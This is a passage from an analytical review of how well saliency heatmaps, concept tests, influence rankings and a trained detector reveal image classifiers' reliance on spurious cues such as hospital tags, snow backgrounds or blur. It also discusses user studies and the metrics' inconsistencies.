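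Some of the drop may come from the measure, SSIM. The ideal heatmap for blur marks the whole background, so a real heatmap has much less blank area in common with it. A heatmap of scattered bright dots would also match it badly, even if every dot fell on the background. The paper gives no FAM-GT scores for blur, so it is not clear how well a clean model's heatmaps would score. Most methods also did poorly in the bird experiments, which did not use SSIM, so the measure probably does not explain the whole drop.

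The appendix has a more serious inconsistency. Separate tables for the hand X-rays list a score called "SISM-GT", which the paper never defines. It is probably the similarity between the ideal heatmap and the cue-reliant model's heatmap of an image with the cue, which would make it the same quantity as K-SSD. The two sets of scores are fairly close for the tag but very different for blur.

| Method, hand X-rays with blur | K-SSD | SISM-GT |
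|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.92 |

If the right-hand column is correct and means what its name suggests, three of the methods mark blur about as well as they mark a tag, or better. Adebayo and colleagues do not explain the difference. They describe all the methods as struggling with blur, which is consistent with the lower scores.

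Adebayo's thesis doesn't resolve the matter, because it repeats the tag results but has neither set of blur scores. Three of the four high scores (0.70, 0.49 and 0.92) also appear, in the same positions, in the thesis's table on pictures of clothes, where 0.49 and 0.92 belong to other methods. Neither work explains this overlap. Scores may have been mixed up between tables, but the overlap isn't enough to establish that. The lower scores are the better basis for a judgement, but the blur result needs replication before anyone relies on its exact size.

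There is less evidence on stripes. The paper describes the results as similar to those for the tag but gives no table of K-SSD, FAM or CCM for stripes. The only stripe scores are in the tables with the undefined measure, where they range from 0.59 to 0.89.

### Whether a different heatmap would alert anyone

The paper's case about unknown cues depends heavily on CCM. For Guided Backpropagation, CCM with the tag is 0.64 to 0.75, so a cue-reliant model's heatmaps of untagged images look much like a clean model's and are unlikely to alert anyone. For the other three methods, CCM is only 0.32 to 0.42, which is within or just above the range the paper calls weak similarity. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless read CCM as showing that the methods give no sign of an unknown tag. The low scores for these three methods don't support that conclusion, because by the paper's definition a high CCM makes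 an alert unlikely.

They also observe that FAM is typically higher than CCM, and infer that the methods are more likely to raise a false alarm than to warn of a defective model. But a low CCM is a good result for a method, so the comparison seems backwards. For the same three methods, CCM is lower with blur than with the tag on every task. If a low CCM meant a good chance of discovery, blur would be easier to discover than the tag, which is hard to believe when the heatmaps mark blur so poorly.

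A low CCM shows that two heatmaps differ, but the engineer has only the one from the model she was asked to check. If she also had a model she knew to be clean, she could use that model instead. SSIM also measures only how much the heatmaps differ. A CCM of 0.37 could result if the cue-reliant model's heatmap had a bright spot in the empty corner where the tag usually sits, which a radiologist would find odd, or if its highlights had moved from one finger joint to another, which would look reasonable.

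She might still get a reference by training a few models herself, perhaps on X-rays from another hospital, and looking for a model whose heatmaps stand out. (Researchers have also trained a detector to tell the two kinds of model apart by their heatmaps.) She would need to know how much the heatmaps of two clean models normally differ, because networks that start from different random weights can reach the same answers in different ways. A CCM of 0.37 would be a strong warning if two clean hand models scored 0.9 against each other, but it would have nothing to do with the tag if they also scored 0.37.

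Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind from different seeds, so they could have made this comparison, but they do not report it. This is the most important gap in the CCM results, and it would take little work to fill.

Adebayo's thesis has a rough substitute, from a test of whether heatmaps reveal wrong labels. The test compared a network trained to tell birds from dogs with one whose training data had 10% of the labels flipped. With every method tested, the two networks' heatmaps for the same image had an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. By that standard, an SSIM of 0.37 indicates a large difference, and the tag would be a plausible cause.

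However, the standard may not apply to X-rays. In the thesis's experiment with pictures of clothes, the four methods gave scores between 0.46 and 0.82 when one network had learned to recognise clothes and the other had learned digits, animals or everyday objects. The two networks' training had nothing in common, yet their heatmaps matched better than those of two X-ray models that differ in their use of a tag. SSIM evidently depends so much on the pictures and networks that scores from different experiments can't be compared directly. The cue probably causes some of the difference that CCM measures, but how much is unknown.

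### Concepts, training examples and image segments

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that are not attribution methods. The first, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies through example images, such as X-rays with a tag. A linear classifier learns to separate these images from others using the network's internal activations, which gives a direction that represents the concept. TCAV then measures how sensitive the class score is to a step in that direction. For the hand X-rays, the researchers supplied the three planted cues and six clinical concepts (three groups of finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist), with 325 radiologist-annotated images per concept. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on blur, when they tested the cue itself. When they tested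 only the clinical concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish cue-reliant models from clean ones for any of the cues, though with so few concepts it could have missed a real difference. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the attribution methods, with no sign that the clean models relied on the cues.

Influence functions use training examples instead of concepts. They rank training images by how much the model's error on a given test image would change if each counted slightly more in training. The estimate is −gₜᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, where gₜ and gᵢ are the gradients of the error on the test image and the training image with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. This is slow to compute and can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues used a simpler linear model that imitates the network (the correlation between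 their outputs was 0.87). For all three cues, including blur, when the test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it if the model relied on it. The investigator still has to pick a test image with the cue and notice what the top-ranked images have in common, which is easier for a tag than for blur. A common quality check, which counts how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image, could also make a defective model look more trustworthy, because cue-reliant models did better on it than clean ones.

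TCAV needs someone to name the concept, which a method called ACE tries to avoid. ACE cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and treats each group as a possible concept, so it could find a tag that nobody had thought of. Adebayo and colleagues checked the segmentation step on images with the planted cues. It isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. They take this as a sign that ACE might miss hidden cues. ACE might still find the tag, because it pools segments from many images. At that rate, forty tagged X-rays would yield about ten segments that show the tag, which might be enough to form a group, but the check didn't include the grouping step. Pooling more images won't help with blur if the segmentation never separates it from the rest of the picture.

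### Advice for cues that a person can see

Adebayo and colleagues limit their practical advice to visible cues that the investigator already suspects. With an attribution method, she should make heatmaps for the class associated with the cue, using images that contain it. With TCAV, she should supply the cue as a concept and test it against that class. To rank training examples, she should start from a test image that contains the cue.

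The false alarm scores limit what the engineer can learn from a heatmap this way, even if she picks the right X-rays and the right grade. On knee X-rays, a clean model's heatmaps match the ideal almost as well as a cue-reliant model's do, and the averages differ by 0.01 to 0.13. A mark over the tag is therefore only weak evidence that the model relies on it. The spurious score would test her suspicion more directly.

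## Whether people notice a cue they have not been told about

Four experiments with image classifiers have tested whether people notice anything wrong with a heatmap, which similarity scores don't measure. In the earliest, nearly all participants realised that a classifier was using snow. In the most recent experiment that used ratings, people who saw heatmaps became less sure of a defective model, but the typical participant did not reject it.

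### Huskies, wolves and snow

LIME's developers reported the earliest experiment in 2016. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, that took its input from an early layer of Inception, a large pre-trained network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

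The participants were 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

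| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Of the 15 students who had not mentioned snow at first, at least 13 did so after seeing the explanations. That is at least 87%, well above the 50% chance of recognising a problem that the earlier calculation assumed for a viewer, although these students saw ten explanations instead of one. The explanations also helped those who had already thought of snow. Before seeing them, the students had speculated about other patterns too, and afterwards they were much more certain that snow was the deciding factor.

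The paper doesn't report how individual students changed their answers, but chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 12 to 25. In the least favourable case that fits the totals, 15 students began to mention snow and two stopped. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur in about two of every thousand experiments. Chance is harder to rule out for the fall in trust. The totals fit anything from seven students losing trust and none gaining it to ten losing it and three gaining it. Under the same assumption, a split that uneven would occur about 2% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second.

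The experiment had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have thought of snow on a second look anyway, especially after being asked how the classifier works, since that question hints that it may be doing something odd. The experiment also had no reliable classifier for comparison. LIME might have made the students suspicious of a good model as well, in which case their distrust would be weak evidence of LIME's value for auditing. LIME's developers acknowledge that the sample was small.

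### Predicting the classifier's answers

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) used huskies and wolves again, but measured understanding by whether people could predict the classifier's answers on new images, including its mistakes. A person who understands a classifier should be able to do this, and she doesn't have to put the cue into words or answer questions about trust.

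In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, 242 crowd workers each completed three sessions of the husky and wolf task. In each session, they studied five training images, then predicted the classifier's answers on seven test images. The classifier was wrong on half of the examples.

This high error rate makes the results easier to interpret. A participant who assumes the classifier recognises the animals will always predict the true species and be correct about half the time, which is no better than guessing. To do much better, she has to work out that the classifier's answer depends on the background.

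Some participants saw no explanations, and their accuracy serves as the baseline:

utility = (accuracy of people who saw explanations) / (accuracy of people who did not)

If people without explanations predicted 60% of the answers and people with heatmaps predicted 75%, for example, the utility would be 1.25. Several attribution methods helped people predict the classifier's answers in this task, but not in every other task in the paper. Colin and colleagues say the failures occur because a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what the classifier detects there. Location is nearly enough for huskies and wolves, because heatmap colour beside the animal instead of on it points to the background. Location would help much less if two classes differed in a detail of the same body part.

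The result is encouraging for auditing because nobody told the participants about the background, and crowd workers need no training in machine learning. But someone can predict a model's answer without objecting to the reason for it. A participant could learn to predict "wolf" for every snowy picture and think this a sensible way to recognise wolves. Similarly, the engineer could learn that her model gives tagged knees a high grade and assume that the hospital that uses the tag treats sicker patients.

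*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* cites Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020), who found that layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting its output on new images.

### Ten dog breeds on ten backgrounds

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* also reports an experiment with 54 people recruited through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some experience of machine learning. Participants played the part of a quality tester at a start-up that sells animal classifiers, and judged whether each model was ready for customers.

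The cue-reliant model was a ResNet-50 that the researchers had fine-tuned on photographs of ten dog breeds, with 350 training images per breed. They had replaced the background of every photograph with one assigned to the breed. Beagles appeared in a canyon, pugs on a highway, Chihuahuas against a blue sky and Great Pyrenees in snow. The test photographs had the same backgrounds. Participants looked at four breeds at a time, and each photograph came with the model's answer and a heatmap made with the input gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated whether the model was ready, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason, which they could choose from four prepared answers or write themselves. Each person answered 21 questions, plus a repeated one as an attention check.

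| Heatmap | Clean model: median | Clean model: mean | Cue-reliant model: median | Cue-reliant model: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3.77 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2.81 | 3 | 3.05 |

The paper describes participants as uncertain about the cue-reliant model, because their ratings varied widely and some still recommended it. They rejected models with other defects much more firmly. A model trained on random labels, for example, received median ratings of 1 or 2. But people rejected those models mainly because they could see that the answers were wrong. The cue-reliant model's answers were probably mostly right, since the photographs had the backgrounds it had learned. Its median of 2 with the input gradient or SmoothGrad, two points below the clean model's, is therefore a fairly strong reaction.

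No group saw the photographs without heatmaps, so the photographs themselves could have caused some of the doubt. A pug pasted onto a highway, for example, looks strange with any heatmap. The ratings with Integrated Gradients are evidence that the photographs were not the main cause. If they had been, those ratings should also have been lower for the cue-reliant model than for the clean one, but the mean was slightly higher.

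The paper's significance tests compare the three methods for the same model. People rated the cue-reliant model significantly higher with Integrated Gradients than with SmoothGrad or the input gradient, and the difference between those two could be chance (p = 0.14). The paper does not test whether people rate the cue-reliant model lower than the clean one when both come with the same kind of heatmap, which would matter more to an auditor. The drops of 1.5 and 1.8 points with the other two methods are large on a five-point scale and probably real, but the rise of 0.24 with Integrated Gradients could easily be noise.

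Many participants seem to have noticed something, judging by the reasons they gave. With each of the three methods, a majority said that the heatmap for the cue-reliant model did not highlight the part of the image they expected. This was one of the prepared answers, so some participants may have thought of it only because it was listed, and a person could choose it without realising that the background was the cue. Even so, a heatmap can look wrong to most viewers while a fair number of them still consider the model fit to sell.

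### What the dog and bird network was using

The evidence that heatmaps marked the planted backgrounds comes from another model in the same paper, a small network trained to tell dogs from birds. The researchers set every dog against a bamboo forest and every bird against the sky. The network then classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy.

They compared its heatmaps with an ideal heatmap that marks only the background. The average SSIM was 0.62 for the input gradient, 0.63 for SmoothGrad and 0.70 for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients therefore scored highest, but it did worst in the user experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and pictures, but it is a reason not to treat a similarity score as a substitute for asking people.

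The paper relies more on a second, relaxed comparison, in which all the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The researchers made the target for this comparison by weighting the ideal heatmap by the method's own heatmap of the empty background. A method therefore scores well if it treats the background similarly with and without the animal, which it could do even if it mostly responded to edges in the picture. VarGrad, a relative of SmoothGrad that uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average, scored 0.075 against the ideal heatmap but 0.98 against the relaxed target. The first set of scores is better evidence that the methods mark the background.

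Zhou and colleagues dispute whether an ideal heatmap should mark only the background, since a network trained on such data can also succeed on the animals alone. A network that succeeds on empty backgrounds can answer correctly from the background alone, but it may still use the dog when there is one, so a heatmap with some colour on the dog could be right.

The dog's outline creates a second problem. If a heatmap marks the whole bamboo forest except for a sharp, dog-shaped hole, the network might be using the forest, or it might be using the edge of the hole, which shows that there is a dog. The network's 97% accuracy doesn't depend on outlines, because the empty backgrounds had none, but the ideal heatmap is consistent with both explanations.

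Even if both objections are right, a network that labels an empty bamboo forest as a dog would be unsafe to use on photographs taken elsewhere. It is still unknown how much the network relies on the background when an animal is present. Testing it on pictures of dogs against the sky and birds in the forest would help to settle this, because the animal and the background would suggest different labels.

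The same uncertainty affects the user experiment, although Zhou and colleagues aimed their objection at the dog and bird data. The paper describes the check on empty backgrounds only for the small network, not for the ResNet-50 that participants judged. That model had already been trained before the researchers fine-tuned it, so it may have recognised the breeds partly from the dogs themselves. If so, the model was partly sound, and some of the people who gave it a 3 judged it reasonably.

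### Two hundred participants, with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues addressed two of these gaps in 2022 by adding a group without explanations and by varying what people knew. Their 200 participants had more mixed backgrounds than the students in the earlier experiments. Thirty were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, and 52 were unfamiliar with the subject.

The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one group that the model might rely on spurious cues. The participants then judged dog-breed classifiers using SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV concept scores, a ranking of influential training images, or the model's predictions alone. As in 2020, they rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to recommend the model, this time for deployment, and gave a reason.

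The table shows the median ratings. The asterisks are the paper's marks for statistical significance.

| Explanation | Clean model, not warned | Clean model, warned | Cue-reliant model, not warned | Cue-reliant model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influence ranking | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who had not been warned gave the cue-reliant model a median rating of 4 if they saw only its predictions and 3 if they saw an explanation from any of the methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for these participants, because none led them to reject the model conclusively. But the researchers also say that an effective explanation should make people less likely to recommend a cue-reliant model, and by that standard the explanations had some effect.

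A lower rating for the cue-reliant model is useful only if people don't also lower their rating of the clean model. With the influence ranking, both models received a median rating of 3, so it didn't help people tell them apart. With SmoothGrad, the clean model's median stayed at 4 while the cue-reliant model's fell to 3, so the heatmaps helped people tell the models apart, by one point. TCAV produced the same medians as SmoothGrad.

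With SmoothGrad, the medians were 4 and 3 whether or not people had been warned that the model might rely on a spurious cue. This fits poorly with the paper's main message, that explanations can reveal a visible cue if the practitioner knows about it in advance. Knowing what to look for evidently wasn't enough to make people reject the model based on a heatmap.

Among the warned participants, only those with TCAV rejected the cue-reliant model, giving it a median rating of 2. TCAV scores named concepts, so a person who has heard about the cue can look for its score, whereas with a heatmap they have to judge whether the colour over the cue is strong enough to matter. But this group was also less favourable to the clean model, which it rated 3, so the gap between the models was again one point.

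Oddly, participants who were warned but saw no explanations gave the cue-reliant model a higher median rating than the clean one. This may be because they could judge only by the predictions, and the cue-reliant model made fewer visible mistakes. The difference could also be noise, since a few people changing their ratings can move a median by a whole point.

#### What the asterisks compare

The paper describes two statistical analyses and does not say which one the asterisks refer to. The first compares the mean rating for each explanation with the mean for predictions alone, within each column of the table. The second tests whether the type of explanation affects the ratings of a given model, then compares the types in pairs.

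The first is the more likely source. It would explain why the bottom row has no asterisks, since the other rows are compared to it. A pairwise comparison would also be hard to show by marking a single cell. On this reading, the asterisk on SmoothGrad's 3 means that heatmaps changed how people rated the cue-reliant model when nobody had warned them, and that the change is unlikely to be due to chance. The medians suggest that the ratings went down, towards doubt.

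Some asterisks are hard to explain on this reading. Without a warning, SmoothGrad has an asterisk for the clean model, even though it and predictions alone both have a median of 4. The means must differ, but the table doesn't show in which direction. For the cue-reliant model, SmoothGrad's median of 3 has an asterisk without a warning but not with one, although the medians are the same in both groups. The spread of the ratings or the number of people in each group may explain this difference.

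Neither analysis, as the paper describes them, compares the clean model with the cue-reliant model under the same explanation, and the 2020 paper does not make this comparison either. The one-point difference with SmoothGrad is the most relevant result for an audit, but there is no test of whether it could be due to chance.

#### What a median of 3 could mean

The median also doesn't show how many people discovered the cue. If 25 people rate a model, the median is 3 when all of them are unsure, but also when 12 recognise the cue and answer 1, 12 notice nothing and answer 5, and one is unsure. A company could find the cue in the second case by asking several people to look at the heatmaps independently, but extra reviewers would add little in the first.

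The participants' written reasons could distinguish between these cases, but Adebayo and colleagues do not report how many people named the cue. They also don't say which cue the model relied on in this experiment or how many images each person saw. The results therefore show a change in confidence, but not how often participants found out what was wrong.

### Why people caught the wolves and not the dogs

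In the first experiment, 25 of 27 people named the cue, while in the two dog experiments people only expressed doubt about the model. The number of images showing the cue does not seem to explain this difference. If the students in the first experiment saw five photographs of each animal, snow appeared in five of the ten. In the 2020 dog experiment, every photograph of the cue-reliant model's dogs had a planted background, so frequency alone should have made that cue easier to notice.

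How often the same cue appeared with the same answer may matter more. The students saw five snowy scenes, and the classifier answered "wolf" each time. Participants in the dog experiment saw four breeds at once, each on its own background, so they would have had to remember earlier screens to notice that the model always answered "beagle" in a canyon.

Even if snow is easier to recognise and name than most cues, that doesn't explain the 2020 result, because one of the ten backgrounds was snow, and canyons, highways and blue skies are just as easy to name. The difference could matter in the 2022 experiment if the model relied on blur, but this can't be tested because the paper doesn't identify the cue.

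The questions the researchers asked probably explain much more. LIME's developers asked the students directly how the classifier told the animals apart, and they counted any mention of the background as a success. In the dog experiments, participants had to decide whether a model was good enough to sell or deploy. The husky results show that these two measures can disagree. Before the explanations, 17 students distrusted the classifier but only 12 mentioned snow, so at least five distrusted it without having found the cue. Afterwards, at least one student mentioned snow and still trusted the classifier.

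In the 2020 dog experiment, a majority of participants said that the heatmap was not where they expected it to be. If the researchers had asked how the model recognised a beagle, many might have said "by the background", and the results would look much more like those of the husky experiment. The results therefore differ so much partly because of what the researchers counted.

The wrong answers probably also helped the students notice the snow. They saw a husky in snow that the classifier called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky, so both errors matched the background rather than the animal. Twelve students identified the snow from the photographs and answers alone, before they saw any LIME explanations. Colin and colleagues gave their participants even more help of this kind, with errors on half of the examples. In the 2020 experiment, the dogs always appeared on the backgrounds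 the model had learned, so its answers gave people little reason to look for another explanation. That paper found that people judged models mainly by their answers.

Expertise is a weaker explanation. The students had taken machine-learning courses, but most participants in the 2020 experiment also had machine-learning experience, and Colin and colleagues obtained useful predictions from crowd workers. The style of the heatmap may have contributed. LIME marks whole patches of an image, so a viewer can see that a patch contains only snow, whereas the dog experiments used gradient methods that produce finer and often speckled maps. The difference between SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients in the 2020 experiment shows that the choice of method can change how people judge the same model.

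None of the four experiments varied the question or the number of errors while keeping the classifier, images and heatmaps the same, so the separate effects of the two are unknown. But an investigator can easily control both. The engineer with the knee X-rays starts in much the same position as the dog participants, because her test images probably come from the same hospitals as the training data and the model will get most of them right. She can improve her chances of noticing a cue by collecting the model's errors and asking, for each group of heatmaps, how the model seems to tell one grade from another before she decides whether it is good enough. The most useful error would be a tagged healthy knee to which the model gives the grade associated with the tag, like the husky in snow.

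## A trained detector that identifies cue-reliant models from their heatmaps

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heatmaps give no sign of an unknown cue, but they did not report how much the heatmaps of two clean models differ from each other. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, designed a test that accounts for this variation. They trained a classifier, the detector, to tell from a single explanation whether it came from a cue-reliant model or a clean one. On one of their two sets of images, the detector was right almost every time. They conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about a model's reliance on unknown cues, often in a form that people can't see. The information is clearly there, but the detector learned from labelled examples of the same cue it was later tested on, so it is doubtful whether anyone could extract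 it without knowing the cue.

### From divergence to accuracy

The detector stands in for the user. It receives one explanation and classifies the model as "cue-reliant" or "clean". Half of the explanations come from each kind of model, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The Explainer Divergence Score, or EDS, is the detector's accuracy on models not used in its training.

The score has its origin in information theory. For a very good detector,

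loss ≈ 1 − D_JS(explanations from cue-reliant models, explanations from clean models)

The loss is the detector's average penalty for its probability estimates, measured in bits, and is 1 for a detector that always answers fifty-fifty. D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how easy it is to tell two groups apart. It is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations, and 1 if no explanation could come from both.

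Any weakness in the detector adds to the loss, and the detectors were seldom good enough for the approximation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. High accuracy on new models shows that the explanations carry information about the kind of model. A score near 0.5 is weaker evidence that they carry none, because a better detector might succeed. Accuracy can also make the amount of information seem larger than it is. By Fano's inequality, a standard result that the paper does not apply, an accuracy of 0.8 guarantees only about 0.28 of the one bit needed to identify the kind of model with certainty.

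### Two hundred networks for each cue

The networks classified shapes in reduced versions of two public datasets, dSprites (flat shapes such as hearts and ovals) and 3dshapes (rendered solid objects). In each experiment, the researchers paired one class with one of three cues: a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe 9 pixels from the left edge, or random noise added to every pixel. They tuned the training to make the networks rely on the cue as much as possible.

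For each cue, the researchers trained 100 cue-reliant and 100 clean networks from different random starting weights. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind, using images it had not seen. To succeed, the detector has to find a difference between the two kinds that stands out from the ordinary variation among networks of the same kind.

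Integrated Gradients produced the heatmaps. The researchers also tested a version of TracIn, which ranks training images as influence functions do, and Concept Model Extraction, which uses a network's internal activations to predict the concepts present in an image.

### What random noise scores on the earlier measures

Cardozo and colleagues first tried their detector on artificial heatmaps, for a task with hearts and ovals in which a stripe was associated with one shape. The ideal heatmap for a clean model marks only the shape. For a cue-reliant model, it marks the stripe if there is one. If the image belongs to the cue class but has no stripe, it marks the empty place where the stripe would be, as Grad-CAM usually did for the missing white square in *Introduction to Computer Vision*. On images of the other class without a stripe, it marks the shape, as the clean model's heatmap does, so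 the detector can do no better than chance. The detector scored 0.492 on those images and between 0.896 and 0.959 on the rest.

The researchers then added noise to the ideal heatmaps and finally replaced them with pure noise. A good method should score high on EDS and K-SSD and low on CCM and FAM.

| Artificial heatmap | EDS | K-SSD | CCM | FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
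| Ideal with added noise | 0.702 | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Pure noise | 0.512 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Pure noise scores about chance on EDS, while the earlier measures hardly separate it from the ideal. Both have a CCM above 0.99, so a high CCM alone does not show that an explanation is useless. On the paper's real networks, Integrated Gradients had a K-SSD between 0.64 and 0.88, and the K-SSD of pure noise is higher than any of these.

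These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Adebayo and colleagues, who found that two images of random noise have an SSIM below 0.00023. The scale of the heatmaps could explain the conflict. For two unrelated noise images with the same average brightness and the same variance v, the SSIM formula reduces to roughly

K₂ / (2v + K₂)

For pictures with values from 0 to 1, a common value of K₂ is 0.0009. The result is then about 0.0004 if v is 1, and about 0.996 if v is 0.000002. So if a heatmap's values are very small, the constant outweighs them and almost any two heatmaps score as similar. The main text of *Explainer Divergence Scores* doesn't say how its heatmaps were scaled, so this is only a guess.

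The guess limits the criticism. Adebayo and colleagues report a CCM of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of their four methods, so their heatmaps can't have had this problem to the same degree. CCM would then have the opposite flaw, because a method that returned fresh noise for every image would score close to 0, the best possible result. That method would score poorly on K-SSD, since noise would hardly match the ideal heatmap. On either scale, though, CCM alone isn't enough to tell a useful explanation from a useless one.

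### Scores for real heatmaps

The table shows the detector's accuracy on heatmaps from real networks. The estimated 95% confidence intervals are within 0.04 either way.

| Images and cue | Overall | Cue class, with cue | Cue class, no cue | Other classes, with cue | Other classes, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: square | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| dSprites: stripe | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
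| dSprites: noise | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 3dshapes: square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes: stripe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes: noise | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

All of these scores are above chance. The last column is the most surprising, because those images contain neither the cue nor the class that went with it. On 3dshapes, the detector still identified the model from almost every heatmap. The CCM of the 3dshapes heatmaps is 0.81 to 0.85, which counts as high similarity on the scale that Adebayo and colleagues use. By their reasoning, such heatmaps are unlikely to alert anyone, which may be true of people but was not true of the detector.

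The noise cue covers the whole picture, so there is no particular place for a heatmap to highlight, and a viewer would have the same difficulty as with the sepia photographs. The detector did somewhat worse on noise than on the square or stripe, but still much better than guessing.

TracIn was more informative than heatmaps for every cue on dSprites, where it scored 0.80 to 0.89, but it scored only 0.68 to 0.87 on 3dshapes. Concept extraction scored 0.71 to 0.74 on dSprites and 0.57 to 0.72 on 3dshapes. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the images, even when the cues are the same.

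Each score is for a single heatmap, and an investigator can make hundreds for the same model. If the detector's mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 101 heatmaps would raise an accuracy of 0.59 to about 0.97. But the detector could also average 0.59 by being nearly always right about some models and nearly always wrong about others, and then voting would add little. Accuracy for each model would show which is the case, but the main text gives only averages.

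### What the detector may be using

If cue-reliant networks differed from clean ones only in the way the ideal heatmaps do, the scores in the last column would be near 0.5. The detector must therefore be responding to something other than colour over the cue. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a spurious cue can change the features a network extracts even from unrelated classes. This is plausible because a network that recognises hearts by a stripe may learn less about what a heart looks like, which could affect how it separates the other shapes.

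The detector's success with Integrated Gradients could have a simpler explanation. Unless the researchers rescaled the heatmaps, adding up the pixel scores would give the difference between the model's outputs on the image and on the baseline. If cue-reliant networks tend to be more confident, or give a different answer on a black baseline, the detector could identify them without using the location of the colour. A second detector that saw only the networks' outputs would show how much the heatmaps add, but the main text reports no such comparison.

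The detector may also respond to traces of the training data instead of reliance on the cue. A diagram in the paper shows the clean models training on a dataset without the cue, although the text also mentions clean models that "have learned to become invariant". If none of the clean models trained on data containing the cue, every network that did also relied on it, and the detector's scores can't distinguish exposure from reliance. Researchers could test this with a third group of networks, trained on data where the cue is spread evenly over all classes. These networks would be exposed to the cue, but it wouldn't help them predict the class. If the detector classified them as clean, it would be responding to reliance.

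Training can leave traces in a network's weights that classifiers can detect without heatmaps. *MLDS* (2021), which introduces a dataset of trained networks, compares normal networks with ones that contain a backdoor, a hidden response to an attacker's trigger. Simple classifiers learned from the weights of 800 networks of each kind, and most separated the two kinds with high accuracy for four of the five types of network. Since a heatmap depends on a network's weights, it can contain similar traces. A high EDS therefore doesn't show that the attribution method has marked the features the model uses.

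### Why the engineer could not use this detector

Cardozo and colleagues say that the 3dshapes heatmaps for other classes without the cue show no obvious signal that a person could use, but they did not test this on people. Their observation fits the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which heatmaps made people doubt a cue-reliant model but did not lead them to reject it. A heatmap can contain enough information to identify a defective model even if it is of little use to a person looking at it.

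The engineer with the knee X-rays could use a trained detector instead of her own eyes only if she already knew about the hospital tag. The researchers trained a separate detector for each cue and tested it on networks with that same cue. They didn't tell the detector what the cue was or where to look, but it learned from labelled examples how that cue changes a heatmap. The paper attributes the 3dshapes result to a classifier "with sufficient prior knowledge". To train a detector for the hospital tag, the engineer would need dozens of networks that rely on the tag, and she can't make those without knowing about it. If she does know about it, the spurious score is a far easier test.

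A fairer test of unknown cues would train the detector on the square and the stripe, then try it on noise. The main text reports no such test. It reports that the scores hold up under other training procedures and network architectures, but this does not show whether a detector trained on one cue can find another.

Research on backdoors suggests how one might build a more general detector. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes two methods that each train a classifier on many models, half of them with a backdoor. Both methods put the triggers at random positions, which should stop the classifier from learning just one location. One also works on architectures that were not in its training set. Training takes a lot of computation, but checking a new model is very fast.

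Similarly, the engineer could plant many kinds of artefact in her X-rays, train networks on each version, and hold one kind back for the test. But if the hospital's archive already contains the tag, the networks she trains on it as clean examples may rely on the tag too, and the detector will learn to treat its effects as normal. Using X-rays from another hospital might avoid this, but the detector could then flag ordinary differences between hospitals as signs of a spurious cue.

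She would also have to allow for false alarms. Half of the networks in the experiments were cue-reliant. If only one model in ten were, and the detector were right 83% of the time about both cue-reliant and other models, as its best overall score on dSprites would suggest, only about 35% of its warnings would be correct. Even a correct warning would not identify the cue, though it would give her a good reason to keep looking.

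### Related work since 2022

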